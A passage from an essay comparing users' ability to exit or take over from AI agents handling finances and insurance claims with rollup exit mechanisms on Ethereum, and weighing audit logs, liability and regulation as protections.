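The third version has the worst exit even though the agent consults Ruth constantly. Her power to approve transfers lets her block them but not make them herself. This agent would be at Level 4 at most on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale. The trading agent in the second version is closer to Level 5 because it can sell coins without asking her, yet she could leave it tonight. If a company reported only autonomy levels, the third version would look like the cautious choice.

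### Where the comparison with rollups breaks down

Most services that people use through an agent have no shared public record like a rollup's. The insurer Ruth would be arguing with also keeps the official file on her claim. The agent company's log might help her, but she would have to get it from that company, which also has something to lose.

Nadella wants every meaningful action by a model to leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence", which would be useful if customers received a copy. The agent company could also publish a fingerprint of the claim file each day, much as a proposer posts a state root. Ruth could then prove that someone had altered the file later, but not that the agent's original entries were true.

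A larger difference is that nobody can prove an agent's judgement correct. A rollup's earlier records and a list of transactions determine a single correct new state root, and Ethereum can check a proof of it, but no contract could compute whether the agent should have sold Ruth's coins on Tuesday. Algithami also points out that a language model can respond differently to the same request, whereas Ethereum's software gives the same result every time.

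The survey proposes a "Policy Decision Record", a standard way to record how an agent's action was checked against its rules. With such a record, Ruth could show that a sale broke her $100 limit, but she couldn't use it to judge whether a sale within the limit was sensible. The agent's own explanation isn't proof either. Nadella wants to see models' reasoning, but he concedes that nobody yet knows how to make their outputs reliably faithful.

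This limits how far the stages can apply to agents. A rollup can justify removing its council's override by showing that its proof system works, and Stage 2 still leaves users their exit. An agent company has no equivalent proof. A long record of good decisions might justify requiring fewer approvals, but not taking away the user's own login.

People also can't withdraw many services the way they withdraw coins. A coin keeps its value when Ruth moves it from the agent's wallet to her own, but her open insurance claim is worth nothing without the insurer. A place on a hospital waiting list depends on the hospital in the same way, and a seller's reviews depend on the shopping site. For these services, a useful exit lets the user take over from the agent without losing their position. Ruth's insurer would have to keep the original filing date, accept the documents the agent had already sent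 and treat her next letter as part of the same claim. If the insurer is the problem, she may be able to switch companies for future cover, but her claim for the burst pipe has to stay with the current one.

Finally, law can reverse things that code can't. A court can cancel a contract obtained by fraud or order a bank to return money, but a smart contract on Ethereum will pay a thief who has a valid key. Rollups therefore rely on long checks before a withdrawal, while a bank can pay sooner because people may be able to correct a mistake afterwards. This is less likely if the thief has already moved the money.

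Anyone who can reverse a payment can also block one. The Ethereum Foundation wants Ethereum to resist legal restriction as well as technical attack. Such resistance protects users from unjust legal orders, but it also helps thieves evade legitimate ones. For rent and insurance, most people would probably accept the risk of an unjust order to have a court that can help them.

### Why not rely on regulated institutions?

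People who have never owned cryptocurrency might reasonably ask why they need an exit test. Banks and insurers answer to regulators, hold capital against losses and keep records that a court can demand. If a bank fails in the EU, its customers normally get up to €100,000 each within seven working days, which is sooner than Lighter's escape hatch would open. They don't need a key or a Merkle proof to be paid.

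Exits also leave a lot of the work to the user. Ruth has to look after a root key, keep copies of her letters and practise paying the rent. Many people won't do this, and those who rely on an agent because of illness or disability may be the least able to. If the law made agent companies pay for the harm their products caused, users would be protected without having to practise anything. The companies would also have a reason to prevent failures, which they understand better than their customers do.

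Liability can cover harm that an exit can't undo, such as a false statement that costs Ruth her whole claim. The rollup closures also give the argument some support, because identifiable teams arranged the recovery of leftover balances.

Compensation comes after the harm, and only to people who claim it. Ruth's late fee is $80. If customers claimed that fee as rarely as UnitedHealth's patients allegedly appealed, about 0.2% of the time, the agent company could expect to pay 16 cents for each failure. It would have little reason to spend more than that on preventing one. A class action could combine many small claims, unless customers had given up the right to join one. Customers may also get nothing if the company has run out of money.

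Regulating the underlying service may not help if the intermediary fails. Synapse, an American company that connected financial apps to banks, filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. Its records didn't match the banks' records, and more than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million. The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, estimated that between $65 million and $96 million was missing. US deposit insurance didn't cover the loss because it pays only when a bank fails, and none had.

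Those customers had regulated banks behind their apps, but many had no account in their own name that they could use directly. The records of who owned what depended on the company that had collapsed. Their arrangement would have failed the exit test's question about an absent operator before any money went missing.

Regulators don't rely on liability alone. The EU requires banks to have tested plans for leaving important technology suppliers, even though the banks could sue a supplier that failed them. A licensing authority could similarly run the blocked-app test on agent companies before letting them connect to customers' bank accounts. The companies would then have to make the exit simple enough for ordinary customers to complete, which would answer much of the complaint that exits leave the work to the user.

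How much Ruth needs beyond that depends on the task. For her rent and her claim, institutions can provide most of what she needs if she keeps her own login and her own copy of the file. Far fewer institutions protect her coins, and a right to compensation may be hard to enforce if she loses them, so the root key matters most for the coins.
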